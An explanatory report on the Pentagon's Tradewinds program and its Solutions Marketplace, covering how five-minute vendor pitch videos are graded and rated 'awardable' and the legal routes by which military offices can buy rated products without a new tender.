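# The Pentagon's Tradewinds program and its five-minute AI pitch videos

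## What Wired reported, and how the Pentagon usually buys technology

Tradewinds is a US military program for finding and buying artificial intelligence, data and digital technology. Its best-known part is the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online library of videos in which vendors pitch a product to government buyers in five minutes or less. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for AI, sponsors the program. An outside organization, the Applied Research Institute (ARI), manages the Marketplace. "Pentagon" here means the Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since 2025.

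In October 2026 Wired reported that AI firms can sell to the military through Tradewinds by submitting a five-minute pitch video, without a traditional tender. In a tender, an agency publishes a specific need, invites bids and chooses between them. Wired named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the participants in Tradewinds.

A company that submits a five-minute video is only making a pitch. Reviewers approve or reject it, and an approved product becomes "awardable", which means it is eligible for a contract. A sale happens only if a military office picks the product from the library and signs a contract for it, though a reader could easily take the story to mean that the video alone is enough. An office can approve or even buy software that nobody in government has tried.

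### What was already public

The program was public well before Wired's report. The Marketplace opened in November 2022. About a year later, Bonnie Evangelista, then the CDAO's execution lead for Tradewinds, described the five-minute format in a radio interview with Federal News Network, which covers the management of the US government. She described it again in April 2024, in Nextgov's *DOD is looking to grow its marketplace for speedy acquisitions*. Vendors also advertise their approvals. On September 17, 2026, a few weeks before Wired's report, Edwards (2026) relayed one contractor's announcement about its software platform in *NT Concepts' PLANK Earns Dual Tradewinds 'Awardable' Status*.

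Neither of the earlier interviews listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as a participant. Evangelista talked about start-ups and small businesses that struggle to start doing business with the government.

All three companies had also dealt with the Pentagon outside Tradewinds. The Intercept (2026) obtained paperwork for separate deals of July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, under which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build AI prototypes. Anthropic is the surprising name on Wired's list because the Trump administration designated it a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 and blacklisted it from federal contracting (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). A company's presence in Tradewinds does not by itself show that the Pentagon is buying from it.

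### The ordinary route for a newcomer

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. An underlying law, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, generally requires agencies to let all qualified suppliers compete.

A small firm with a program that sorts drone footage, for example, cannot start a tender by offering it to the military. A military office must first decide that it needs such a program, write a requirement for it and find the money. A contracting officer, the official with legal power to sign contracts for the government, then turns the requirement into a solicitation and publishes it. The solicitation sets out what the office wants, which contract clauses will apply, when bids are due and how the office will judge them.

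The firm responds with a written proposal, which typically includes a technical section, a price and evidence of similar past work, which a newcomer may not have. Evaluators judge the proposals against the published criteria, sometimes after rounds of questions and revised bids, and the contracting officer makes the award.

Losing bidders can then ask the agency for an explanation and file a protest with the agency itself, with the Government Accountability Office (the audit arm of Congress) or with the Court of Federal Claims. A prompt protest to the Government Accountability Office normally freezes the contract until that office rules, which can take up to 100 days. Large awards attract such challenges. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes an August 2026 case in which a contractor sued over a $450 million Army award and alleged that the Army had inappropriately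 used AI in making it.

An agency can also skip the competition and buy from a single company, but it then has to justify the choice. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a memo that orders agencies to find uses for software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, without mentioning the justifications that such purchases require. Tradewinds officials, by contrast, treat the review of the videos as the competition, so they consider later purchases from the library competitive.

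Most contractors take at least 18 months to win their first government contract, according to a Pentagon figure that Nextgov reported in April 2024. This is a newcomer's wait for a first contract, not necessarily the length of any single tender. Nextgov set the figure beside the claim that the Marketplace greatly shortens the time companies need to connect with interested customers, but that connection comes well before a signed contract. A fair comparison would use the time from submitting a video to signing a contract, which Evangelista did not give in either interview.

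Besides the time involved, a firm has to know that a need exists before it can bid, and people inside the system hear about needs first. Evangelista told Nextgov that the complaint she heard most from industry was about access to soldiers who could explain their problems to the people building the products. Companies with money can also seek access through lobbying. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that defense-specific lobbying spending by nine AI companies in the defense business grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. That is still modest compared with what the five largest traditional arms companies spend.

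After the Marketplace's first four years, heads of defense technology companies were still calling the Pentagon's bureaucracy "Industrial Age" at a business forum in Detroit in November 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’*. These companies stand to gain from faster buying. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gave a reason for caution in a March 2026 report on the business of military AI, warning that there were too few safeguards to account for the costs and risks of AI warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was by then leading a broader overhaul of how the Pentagon buys.

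### Where Tradewinds came from

Pentagon officials heard pitches from AI companies before Tradewinds existed. In May 2019 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, held a pitch day for six firms. Each had about ten minutes to present and five for questions, National Defense (2019) reported. The panel included the center's director, Jack Shanahan, the chief scientist of Air Force Space Command and two venture capital investors. Shanahan said afterwards that everything presented had "some applicability" to the center's work. An office that sends no one to a live event like this misses the pitches.

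Tradewinds began with a contract in February 2021. Nextgov reported that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Army's contracting command at Rock Island, Illinois, hired the Indiana Innovation Institute (now the Applied Research Institute) to set up an online "ecosystem" for buying AI more quickly. The program's video library, the Marketplace, followed in November 2022.

The two names are easy to confuse, and much of the coverage uses them interchangeably. The Department of War's official web page, *Tradewinds*, defines Tradewinds as "a suite of services" for speeding up the adoption of AI, digital and data analytics products. The presentation slides list what the wider portal offers.

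According to the CDAO, government users can use Tradewinds to scout for technology, ask industry for information, publish solicitations, evaluate the responses and make awards. Many of those solicitations use other transaction agreements, which cover research, prototypes or follow-on production and are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Companies can fill in a profile, enter challenges, join communities and submit videos, so they can use Tradewinds without recording a pitch.

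Evangelista told Federal News Network that her team had also been testing AI as a writing assistant for contract officials, in a Tradewinds project that began about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an early demonstration, the tool turned a project title into two paragraphs describing the problem to be solved. She said a group editing together with the tool could agree on a problem statement in 30 minutes, a task that had sometimes taken weeks or months.

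The Marketplace is narrower. The CDAO runs it with ARI and describes it, in the notice that took effect on May 1, 2026, as a long-term, open call for solutions (CDAO, 2026). An ordinary solicitation closes on a set date and covers one need, whereas vendors can answer this call with any product that fits its broad subject. When it announced the Marketplace, the CDAO welcomed US-based companies of any size, along with universities, nonprofits and individuals. Foreign entities could also submit videos if they complied with export laws.

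Vendors get a Tradewinds account for submitting videos but cannot watch other vendors' submissions. Only government users with a .gov or .mil email address can do that. In their review of fiscal 2024, the program's managers wrote that buyers on Tradewinds can "simply browse and buy".

The CDAO, which sponsors Tradewinds, became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported on November 24 in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The change followed an executive order that President Trump signed in September, requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The new name marks no technical milestone, and the order does not change existing AI regulations. Existing programs and industry solicitations continue "uninterrupted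 under the new banner", according to the Pentagon's announcement, which Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reprinted. Most documents about Tradewinds use the old name, so "CDAO" is still the practical term.

The change did reduce what outsiders could learn from the office's website. Vincent found that the redesigned site listed only two leadership positions and no longer gave basic details of the office's structure and priorities.

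### Why officials wanted videos

Evangelista mainly argued that the videos would save buyers time. She told Federal News Network that a government customer will more readily watch five or six short videos than read pages of technical proposals. She also wanted to spare vendors the white papers and "quad charts" (one-page summaries in four boxes) that military offices commonly request. Start-ups already know how to pitch to investors, and she compared the format to *Shark Tank*, the television show in which entrepreneurs do that.

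Applying also takes less work. Skaion, a small security firm, spent three or four days on its video, according to Eric Renouf, the researcher who wrote the script, recorded several takes and stitched them together. Renouf told Nextgov that a traditional proposal would have taken a lot longer. Skaion later won a contract through the Marketplace, so he has reason to speak well of the process, but his claim is believable, and a firm that won nothing would save about as much effort.

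The format also reverses the order of a tender, since the vendor first describes what it already has and an office with a matching problem may find it later. This suits software that no official would have thought to request. But it gives the buyer less information at the start, because a five-minute video can present a claim and perhaps a demonstration, with little room for the technical detail and record of past work that a full proposal can contain.

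Some people inside the government doubted that this was allowed. "There's concerns with the legality and whether this is real," Evangelista told Nextgov in 2024. She attributed the doubts to training, since contracting staff are taught to follow the FAR and find the Marketplace unfamiliar.

Production quality matters little, according to Evangelista. She had seen some vendors film a product demonstration on a phone and add text, and others send in professional productions, but the comments she heard from viewers were mostly about whether the product fitted their mission. Reviewers want answers to a fixed set of questions and some assurance that the vendor is not selling "vaporware", software that exists only in the marketing. Many vendors fail, she said, because they treat the submission like any other promotional video and leave the questions unanswered.

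## How a five-minute video becomes "awardable"

After a panel assesses a vendor's video, a Pentagon official rates the product "awardable" if the vendor answered the questions well enough, and "non-awardable" otherwise. An awardable product goes into the Marketplace, and a military office may then negotiate a contract for it without holding another competition. The rating applies only to the product in the video, so a company needs a separate video and rating for each product.

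The CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025), which sets out the rules, states that the rating "does not guarantee any current or future award". The panel measures the product against needs that some office might have in the future, not against a particular office's requirement. The number of places is not fixed, so two rivals with very similar software can both pass in the same month.

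### The rules in force

The CDAO planned to keep the 2025 announcement, version 9.4, open until May 31, 2026. The office introduced version 10.0 a month early, on May 1, and that call is open until May 31, 2027, according to the Tradewinds listing.

The CDAO (2026) told vendors in its notice of the change that "several areas have been updated" but did not list them. One difference is that the CDAO was calling for "new and novel technology solutions" in September 2025 but calls only for "solutions" in the 2026 notice. It also dropped its earlier wording about advances that are "new as of the date of submission".

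Read literally, the new wording also covers well-established products, but the practical difference may be small. As of November 2026, Tradewinds' *Frequently Asked Questions* still told vendors to explain what innovations their product introduces. It also kept the five-minute limit, the four required parts of the video and the monthly deadline. The more detailed rules below, including the grades and percentages, come from version 9.4, and version 10.0 may have changed some of them.

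### What the vendor sends

The call is open to vendors of any size. Foreign vendors must comply with the export laws of both their own country and the United States. Several organizations can pitch a joint product if the video identifies the lead organization. Vendors pay all their own costs.

The vendor submits a form with the video, giving its legal name, its size and its number in SAM.gov, the government's register of contractors. A company that has not registered yet can enter "NA". The vendor also declares whether it is a "nontraditional defense contractor", meaning a firm that for at least the past year has held no Pentagon work subject to full federal cost accounting standards. It adds a short description and at least five keywords to help buyers find the product.

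The vendor then picks one of 15 subject categories, which range from predictive maintenance and office work to "enhancing lethality". One covers frontier AI, which the CDAO describes in terms of large pre-trained models and autonomous agents. A vendor that cannot decide can choose a catch-all category for "blue sky" ideas. The choice only affects how buyers search the library, though assessors consider whether the product fits at least one of the categories.

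The CDAO collects some answers on the form for future buyers, and the panel does not grade them. The vendor states the product's "technology readiness level" on a nine-step scale, where level 1 can mean paper studies of basic principles and level 9 means a system that has worked in real missions. The vendor also reports the product's security status, including any authority to operate, the formal approval a system needs before it may run on a government network. An early prototype with no security approval can therefore earn the same rating as software that the military already uses every day.

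The video itself must cover four subjects. The small firm with a program that sorts drone footage, for example, would have to work through them roughly as follows:

1. **Defining the problem.** Analysts have more footage than they can watch. The firm explains how serious this is and whether it affects one unit or much of the military.
2. **Accelerating the mission.** The firm describes its program, gives the technical reasons why it should work and cites data to support them. It also names anything else that a buyer would need, such as particular computer hardware. If the program is at level 6 or above, the firm must include a demonstration. A firm with a less mature program explains how it plans to finish it.
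3. **Advancing the state of the art.** The firm explains what the program would change for the military, who already uses it and why the alternatives are worse.
4. **Business model.** The firm explains how it charges, for example through a fixed-price license. It can mention prices that are already public but must leave out confidential rates.

The video and the form must contain no classified, proprietary or export-controlled information. The CDAO also bans "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is sensitive but not secret. The video cannot carry any marking that limits its use, apart from a copyright notice. These bans make sense because anyone with a federal government account can search the library, but they also keep some good evidence from the panel. If the drone firm's best results come from a classified trial, or from a customer that wants them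 kept confidential, it cannot include them.

A vendor that submits a video allows the government to share it internally, transcribe it and use it to train staff. The vendor still owns the video and can have it removed at any time.

### From upload to decision

Marketplace staff first check whether the submission follows the rules, aiming to finish within one business day. They confirm that the video plays, has clear sound and readable charts, and covers all four subjects. They also look for forbidden markings, compare the company's stated size with its SAM.gov record, and make sure the product fits one of the categories. Staff most often reject videos for running longer than five minutes. A vendor whose submission fails gets an email describing the fault and can send a corrected version, which counts as a new submission.

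A panel of at least three people then assesses the video. CDAO rules require one member each from government, industry and academia, and the outside members sign nondisclosure agreements. Tradewinds describes the reviewers as technical specialists in fields such as AI and cybersecurity, and acquisition professionals who know how a product gets into a military program. It matches them to each submission by expertise. Reviewers can ask the vendor to clarify something in the video or on the form.

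The panel writes an assessment of each product and recommends a rating. A government employee, the Government Selecting Official, makes the final decision. Products in two special categories skip the panel because they have already been through a competition.

The process runs in monthly batches. If a vendor submits a video on June 10, staff should check it by the next business day. The video then waits until the June pool closes at noon Eastern time on June 30. The panel assesses the pool in July, and the vendor should have its result by July 30, 50 days after submitting, though the CDAO may take longer when it receives many submissions.

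A video that arrives on the morning of June 30 gets its result after only 30 days, on the same day as the one from June 10. A video that arrives that afternoon goes into the July pool and waits until about August 30. Submitting on the last morning is risky, however, because staff may not report a fault before the deadline, and a vendor whose video is ten seconds too long would then lose a month.

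These dates cover the rating but not the wait for a buyer. The vendor cannot see which officials are browsing the library or use it to make first contact with them.

### How the panel grades a video

Assessors grade each of the four subjects as marginal, acceptable, good or outstanding. The subjects carry different weights.

| Subject | Weight | What earns "marginal" | What earns "outstanding" |
|---|---|---|---|
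| Problem | 15% | An unclear or incomplete account of the problem | A precise account of the problem and how widely it reaches |
| Solution | 40% | Little or no description, no technical rationale, or reliance on technology that is not feasible | A compelling explanation with cited data and a strong plan for handling technical risks |
| Advance on current technology | 35% | Nothing new, and no meaningful comparison with alternatives | Convincing novelty and a persuasive comparison, with evidence |
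| Business model | 10% | A missing or poorly defined model | A clear pricing structure with strong evidence that it works, such as paying customers |

The names of the grades sound more favorable than their definitions. For the solution, "Acceptable" means a partial or vague explanation with a weak or incomplete technical rationale. "Good" is the lowest grade that requires a credible scientific or technical basis.

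The grades and criteria have changed. In the CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Customer Handbook* (2023), the scale ran from "unsatisfactory" to "superior", and the description of the problem counted for 10 percent. Assessors also had to estimate how much better the product would be than existing technology "if successful", and how much of the Pentagon a finished version could affect. The 2025 rubric relies less on such forecasts and more on evidence, including customers and comparisons with other approaches.

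A simple calculation shows how much the weights matter. It assigns 1 point to marginal, 2 to acceptable, 3 to good and 4 to outstanding, then takes the weighted average of the four grades as the score. These point values are illustrative and do not come from the CDAO.

Suppose one vendor describes the problem superbly, gives a good account of its product and of what is new about it, and barely mentions its business model. Its grades are 4, 3, 3 and 1:

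(0.15 × 4) + (0.40 × 3) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.10 × 1) = 2.95

Another vendor is outstanding on the problem and the business model but vague about the product and what is new about it. Its grades are 4, 2, 2 and 4:

(0.15 × 4) + (0.40 × 2) + (0.35 × 2) + (0.10 × 4) = 2.50

The second vendor's grades add up to more, 12 against 11, but its weighted score is lower. The solution and the advance on current technology make up 75 percent of the score, so improving both by one grade adds 0.75 points, as much as raising both of the other subjects from marginal to outstanding. A vendor that divided its five minutes according to the weights would spend 45 seconds on the problem, two minutes on the solution, one minute and 45 seconds on the advance on current technology, and 30 seconds on the business model.

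Nobody outside the program can tell from these scores whether either vendor would pass, because version 9.4 contains no pass mark and no formula for combining different assessors' grades. A cutoff of 2.75 would admit the first vendor and reject the second, while a cutoff of 3 would reject both. It is also unclear whether one marginal grade is enough to disqualify a video. Vendors can use the weights to decide where to put their effort, but the selecting official keeps a good deal of discretion.

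### Weak products, bad pitches and old technology

A polished pitch for a weak product can pass. For example, a program might write fluent summaries of intelligence reports but leave out an important detail in one report out of ten. Its vendor could still define the problem precisely, cite published research, name two paying customers and show the program summarizing a report it handles well. Experts on the panel would probably notice a claim that contradicted known science, but they would have little chance of noticing the missing details, because the vendor chose the demonstration and the panel does not run the software.

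This program would be awardable. If a buyer later found the fault, that would not mean the panel had broken its rules, because the panel had judged an explanation and the evidence in it.

A good product can also fail. Suppose a company's software has reliably predicted engine faults for an airline for years. The founder spends four minutes on the cost of grounded aircraft, describes the software vaguely and hardly mentions the alternatives or the price. Grades of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would give a score of 1.85 on the illustrative scale. The assessors could ask the founder to clarify a point, but they have to grade the submission, and an assessor who knows the software is excellent has no separate box to record that.

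A harder case is a good, well-pitched product that isn't new. A reliable program for turning scanned forms into text might earn 4 on everything except its advance on current technology, where it gets 1. It would score 2.95, the same as the vendor that neglected its business model. Yet it could still be the best product in the library for an office with a warehouse full of paper forms.

The vendor could get around this by presenting the program as a tool for some military task that nobody has automated before, since the rubric counts a new application of an existing technology as new. Whether such programs fare better under version 10.0, with its broader invitation, depends on whether the CDAO also changed the grading.

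### Trying again

A rejected vendor receives its grades and the assessors' comments and suggestions. It can resubmit in any later month, as many times as it likes, while the call remains open, but it has to label each new video as a resubmission.

The Marketplace's manager, ARI, also offers weekly sessions called "Real People Time", where its staff go through the comments with the vendor and help it plan a stronger video. Vendors can also study a checklist and some of the top-scoring submissions on the Tradewinds website.

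Each new attempt takes at least another month. A vendor that submits a video on June 10 and is rejected on July 30 could send a new one before noon the next day, but if it wants to discuss the comments first, it will usually end up in the August pool. It would then hear back around the end of September, more than three months after its first submission.

This generosity makes sense for the company with the engine software, which needs a better script, not a better product. It also makes the rating easier for everyone else to earn. Suppose a borderline product has an independent 30 percent chance of passing on each attempt. Its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 66 percent, even if the product doesn't improve. In practice the odds should rise with each attempt, because the vendor has read the previous panel's objections. A buyer who sees "awardable" therefore knows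 that the product passed, but not how many attempts it took.

The rules are less thorough about mistakes in the other direction, because Version 9.4 provides no routine reassessment of products that have already passed. A vendor cannot edit its video after submitting it, so to present new features it must make another video and go through the panel again. It may leave the old one in the library in the meantime. Software can change a great deal in that time, so the buyer has to check whether the product on offer still matches the video.

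### When assessors judge their competitors

An assessor from industry may work for a company that sells a product very similar to the one in the video. The CDAO recognizes this as a potential conflict of interest. The FAR does not allow the government to hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers or a competitor's without proper safeguards.

To prevent the clearest conflict of interest, the CDAO bars assessors from grading their own products or those of a company in which they have any financial interest. They must disclose such interests, certify that they understand the ban and take government ethics training before they assess anything.

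Assessors are still allowed to grade a competitor's product. The CDAO considers this a smaller risk, partly because the videos contain no proprietary information and the rubric is public. It also notes that each panel has at least three members from different backgrounds, that a government official makes the final decision, and that the panel is not choosing a supplier for a specific requirement. The CDAO says these features only "partially mitigate" the conflict, so the government also monitors assessors' ratings for inconsistencies.

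Keeping trade secrets out of the video protects the vendor from theft, but it does not make a competitor judge the video more fairly. It helps more that no specific contract is at stake, because an assessor does not win a sale by marking down a rival. The assessor's employer could still benefit, though, if the rival stayed out of the library for another month or two.

A panel of three also gives one person considerable influence. If two assessors grade everything as good and the third, a competitor, grades everything as marginal, a simple average on the illustrative scale falls from 3 to about 2.33. The selecting official can read the written comments and discount an unfair one. Monitoring should help catch an assessor who is repeatedly harsh, but a single low grade for one rival would look much like an honest disagreement.

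Excluding all competitors might make a panel easier to impress, because in a specialized field the people who best understand a product often work for companies that make similar ones. A reasonable compromise would be for assessors to tell the selecting official whenever they compete with a vendor. The ethics training covers a duty to identify competitors, but the CDAO does not explain in the announcement what happens after an assessor identifies one.

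A rejected vendor has little chance of investigating its rejection, because Tradewinds does not release the names of assessors. The vendor can dispute the final rating, but the dispute goes to the Government Selecting Official, who made the original decision.

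## Why an approved product can be bought without a new tender

The CDAO describes the videos in the Marketplace as "post-competition", meaning that a product rated "awardable" counts as having already been through the competition the law requires.

This status also means that purchases from the library do not need the written justification normally required to buy from a single company, according to the CDAO's *Acquisition Guide* (2025), a manual for contracting staff. Vendors use this as a selling point. Scale AI, a data and AI company, tells government buyers on its *Contracts* page that the videos are awardable "in a style similar to a Sole Source".

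### The argument, step by step

The CDAO's legal case has three premises:

1. The Pentagon must use competition when it buys.
2. A standing public call counts as competition if it is open to all and reviewers judge the responses on published criteria.
3. The result remains valid for later purchases by any Pentagon office.

If all three are true, an office that buys an awardable product has already met its duty to compete and doesn't need a tender.

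Under the U.S. Code's *Planning and solicitation requirements* (10 U.S.C. 3206), an agency awarding an ordinary contract must specify its needs and seek bids in a way "designed to achieve full and open competition". The duty to compete is weaker for other transaction agreements, because the Competition in Contracting Act does not cover them. For prototypes, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. 4022) requires competitive procedures only "to the maximum extent practicable".

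The CDAO can point to an explicit rule that treats a public call for proposals as competition. Section 3458 of the U.S. Code, *Authority to acquire innovative commercial products and commercial services*, lets the Pentagon buy through "a competitive selection of proposals resulting from a general solicitation" (an open call on a broad subject), followed by a review of those proposals. Under the section, this method "shall be considered to be use of competitive procedures".

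The Marketplace fits that description fairly well, since the CDAO publishes the call and the rubric, and a panel reviews every eligible video. The term "competitive selection" fits less well because the number of places isn't fixed, so no company loses a place to a better rival. The CDAO could reply that Congress asked for a selection after review, not a ranking.

A skeptic could also question whether a five-minute video is a "proposal". A bid in a tender normally contains a price and a delivery date that the government can accept. The video contains no firm offer, so the buyer has to negotiate all the terms afterwards.

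The statute gives the least support to the CDAO's premise that any office can buy a selected product later. Section 3458 does not mention a library of preselected products, set a time limit between selection and purchase, or require the office that signs the contract to be the one that ran the selection. The CDAO treats this silence as permission. That reading is plausible, but it is an inference, whereas the rule about general solicitations is explicit.

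Anyone with a federal government account can watch the videos, but the CDAO offers purchases "without further competition" only to Pentagon offices. An official at the Department of Agriculture who found a useful product would generally need another legal basis for buying it.

### No prices and no particular need

Assessors compare no prices. Section 3206 normally requires an agency to include cost or price among its evaluation factors, according to the U.S. Code.

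The CDAO's guide includes a sample memo for the contract file. According to the memo, a solicitation need not evaluate price if the agency intends to make an award to every qualifying bidder, and the Marketplace accepts every qualifying video. The memo cites "10 USC 3026", apparently a typo for 3206.

The exception in the U.S. Code is narrower than the memo suggests. It applies to solicitations for multiple "task or delivery order contracts", which are umbrella contracts under which an agency later places orders. The contracts must be for "the same or similar services", and the agency must intend to award one to each qualifying bidder. The Marketplace's products range from maintenance software to wireless scanners, and approval does not give a vendor a contract.

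The CDAO makes a better argument elsewhere in its guide. Section 3458 already counts a general solicitation as competitive, and the rules for such purchases require the contracting officer to consider price "to the extent appropriate" and find the final price fair and reasonable. That probably satisfies the law, though it puts less price pressure on vendors than a tender would. Suppose two companies in the library sell similar transcription software, one for $400,000 a year and the other for $700,000. A tender would make them bid against each other. An office using the library can ask both for quotes, but it can also contact only the more expensive company and accept its published price as reasonable.

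Under section 3206, agencies start from the buyer's need, which the assessment also leaves out. For example, a ship's crew that wants to transcribe speech in a noisy engine room in 2027 might find a 2025 video about transcribing office meetings. The panel would have had no reason to ask how well the software handles engine noise, or whether another company's product handles it better.

The CDAO leaves it to the buying office to define its requirement, research the market and decide whether the product fits. The office can watch competing videos and ask for demonstrations before choosing. These steps reasonably address the worry that it will buy the wrong thing, but they do less for an engine-room audio specialist outside the library. That company could have submitted a video in any month, but nobody invited it to meet this particular need.

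### Four routes to a contract

The CDAO wrote its call to satisfy several laws, so a buyer can choose the type of contract that suits the purchase. The DFARS in the table is the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR.

| Route | Best suited to | Main conditions | Production afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial solutions opening (10 USC 3458, DFARS 212.70) | Commercial products and services | Fixed price; notice to Congress above $100 million | Follow-on contract, possibly from a single source |
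| Prototype agreement (10 USC 4022) | Trials, pilots and new military uses of commercial technology | A nontraditional contractor, cost sharing or another qualifying condition | Follow-on production without a new competition |
| Research agreement (10 USC 4021) | Basic, applied and advanced research | Government money should not exceed the other parties' contribution | Not intended for production |
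| Research announcement (FAR and DFARS Part 35) | Research and early development | Research budget only | Limited initial production |

These routes also exist outside Tradewinds. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth made commercial solutions openings and other transactions the default methods under the Pentagon's preferred process for developing software, according to MITRE's *Acquiring Commercial Solutions*.

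### Commercial solutions openings

A commercial solutions opening is the standing public call that section 3458 allows, and it is the natural route for software that a company already sells. The contract must have a fixed price, although the price can include incentives. The law treats whatever the office buys this way as commercial, even if it would not otherwise meet the definition. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12*, the 2026 version of its rules, confirms that the contracting officer need not make a separate finding that the purchase is commercial.

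Congress loosened the rules for this route in December 2025, in the annual defense policy law. Until then it covered only "innovative" products, defined as technology, or an application of existing technology, that was "new as of the date of submission of a proposal". The change probably explains why the CDAO dropped similar wording from version 10.0 of its call. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), an analysis for defense contractors, concluded that the Pentagon can now use this route as a general tool for buying commercial products.

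Under the same amendment, a senior official no longer has to find in writing that a contract above $100 million would be effective in meeting the military's needs. The U.S. Code records the deletion of that requirement, but the CDAO's guide, which dates from two months before the amendment, still includes it. The Pentagon must still notify the congressional defense committees within 45 days after awarding such a contract.

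Congress also added a right to follow-on production, which means buying more of a product from the same vendor after an initial contract. The follow-on contract can be sole-source, subject to the usual approval rules for such awards. The law also loosened those rules by raising an approval limit for sole-source awards from $10 million to $100 million, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA What Government Contractors Need to Know*.

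The regulations are changing along with the statutes. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that the Pentagon put a rewritten DFARS into effect on February 1, 2026, through temporary orders called class deviations, with formal rulemaking to follow. The rewritten rules still refer to commercial solutions openings under subpart 212.70. Some regulation numbers and dollar thresholds in older Tradewinds documents may be out of date, so buyers should check them first.

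### Prototype agreements

A prototype agreement is a kind of other transaction agreement. "Prototype" here includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes" and a trial of a business process, so a vendor does not have to build a new machine. For example, an office could use a prototype agreement to test whether an existing program for sorting photographs can sort drone footage.

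The agreement must meet at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent.
- All significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the project's cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

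An established arms manufacturer working alone on a $3 million prototype could therefore qualify by covering $1 million of the cost with non-federal money. A nontraditional contractor would not have to contribute anything.

A very large technology company can be "nontraditional", because the status depends on cost accounting rules rather than size. More companies are likely to qualify because the December 2025 law doubled the threshold for full coverage under those rules to $100 million. The National Law Review expects the change to substantially narrow the group of contractors subject to full coverage.

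Large prototypes need extra approval. If a project is expected to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, the head of the contracting activity must determine in writing that the agreement is essential to the prototype's success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must determine that the agreement is essential to "critical national security objectives", and Congress must receive 30 days' notice. At some agencies, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, the director makes both decisions. The CDAO's guide names higher-ranking officials because it follows the rules from before December 2024.

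The buyer and vendor can negotiate most of the terms of an other transaction agreement, which appeals to companies that do not want to adopt government accounting systems. But the CDAO warns that such an agreement is "not always quicker" than an ordinary contract, and only an official with specific authority can sign one.

### From a small trial to a large order

The Pentagon can give participants in a prototype project a production contract "without the use of competitive procedures" if it chose them competitively for the prototype and they completed the project successfully. The CDAO considers an awardable rating enough to meet the competitive selection requirement.

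Suppose an Army office pays $2 million to try the drone-footage program at one base for six months. If the analysts like it and the office declares the trial a success, the Army could then sign an $80 million contract to use the program everywhere, without asking any rival for a bid. The law does not limit how many times more the production contract can cost than the prototype, and the production contract does not have to meet the four conditions for a prototype agreement.

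In this example, the case for skipping a new tender depends heavily on the original competition, in which a panel watched a video before anyone had proposed either the trial or the $80 million purchase. A rival that was not interested in a $2 million trial might have competed hard for the larger contract.

For a follow-on contract above $100 million, a senior official must determine in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress. The $80 million order in the example would fall below that threshold.

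There is still a good case for follow-on production. By the end of the trial, the Army would know much more about the program than it could learn from a written bid. A new tender would delay a useful product, and companies might be less willing to help with trials if a competitor could win the production contract. The Army also doesn't have to buy more, and it can still hold a competition.

This defense depends on the Pentagon judging honestly whether its own project succeeded. As a best practice, the CDAO advises offices to write the possibility of follow-on production and the standard for success into the original agreement. An office that sets the standard after seeing the results could call almost any trial a success.

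A large military technology contract can also go wrong even with a big, experienced vendor. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes an Army contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for augmented-reality headsets. The partnership did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous systems. The contract was not a Tradewinds purchase, but its failure shows why the definition of a successful prototype matters.

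### The research routes

The two research routes are less useful for an office that wants to buy finished software. A research agreement under section 4021 pays for work that advances scientific or technical knowledge and does not duplicate an existing program. Under the CDAO's guide, the government should not contribute more than the other parties do. This limit does not apply to prototype agreements. Pentagon offices also use research agreements less often than prototype agreements, according to the guide.

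A research announcement leads to a contract for basic or applied research, or for early development such as a prototype. The office must pay from its research, development, test and evaluation budget, so a unit with money only for daily operations could not use this route to buy software licenses.

Congress limits production more tightly under research contracts than under prototype agreements. A successful prototype agreement can lead to full production without a new competition. The U.S. Code's *Contract authority for development and demonstration of initial or additional prototype units* allows a research contract to include an option for initial production, but the option can last no more than two years and cover no more than $100 million of work in 2017 dollars. An option for extra units must also stay at the minimum needed to give the agency time to hold a competition for the next contract.

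### Products that skip the panel

The two categories of products that skip the panel have their own sections of the library, which the CDAO calls "aisles". Their vendors still submit the usual video. ARI checks the video and paperwork, normally within three business days, so these vendors don't have to wait for a monthly batch.

One aisle is for products from the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programs, which fund small companies in phases. Phase I typically tests whether an idea is feasible, and Phase II develops it. Phase III continues the work with money from outside the two programs. Under federal law, the competition for the earlier phases also counts for Phase III, so an agency can give the company a new contract without holding another competition.

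The vendor must identify its earlier awards, including the agencies, topics and dates. The CDAO's instructions also mention companies with a "selected / not funded" letter, which suggests that a firm might enter the aisle even if its approved project was never funded.

The other section of the marketplace lists completed prototypes. The vendor uploads a document from a government agency confirming that the agency awarded the prototype competitively and that the vendor completed it successfully. A buyer can then use the follow-on production authority in section 4022.

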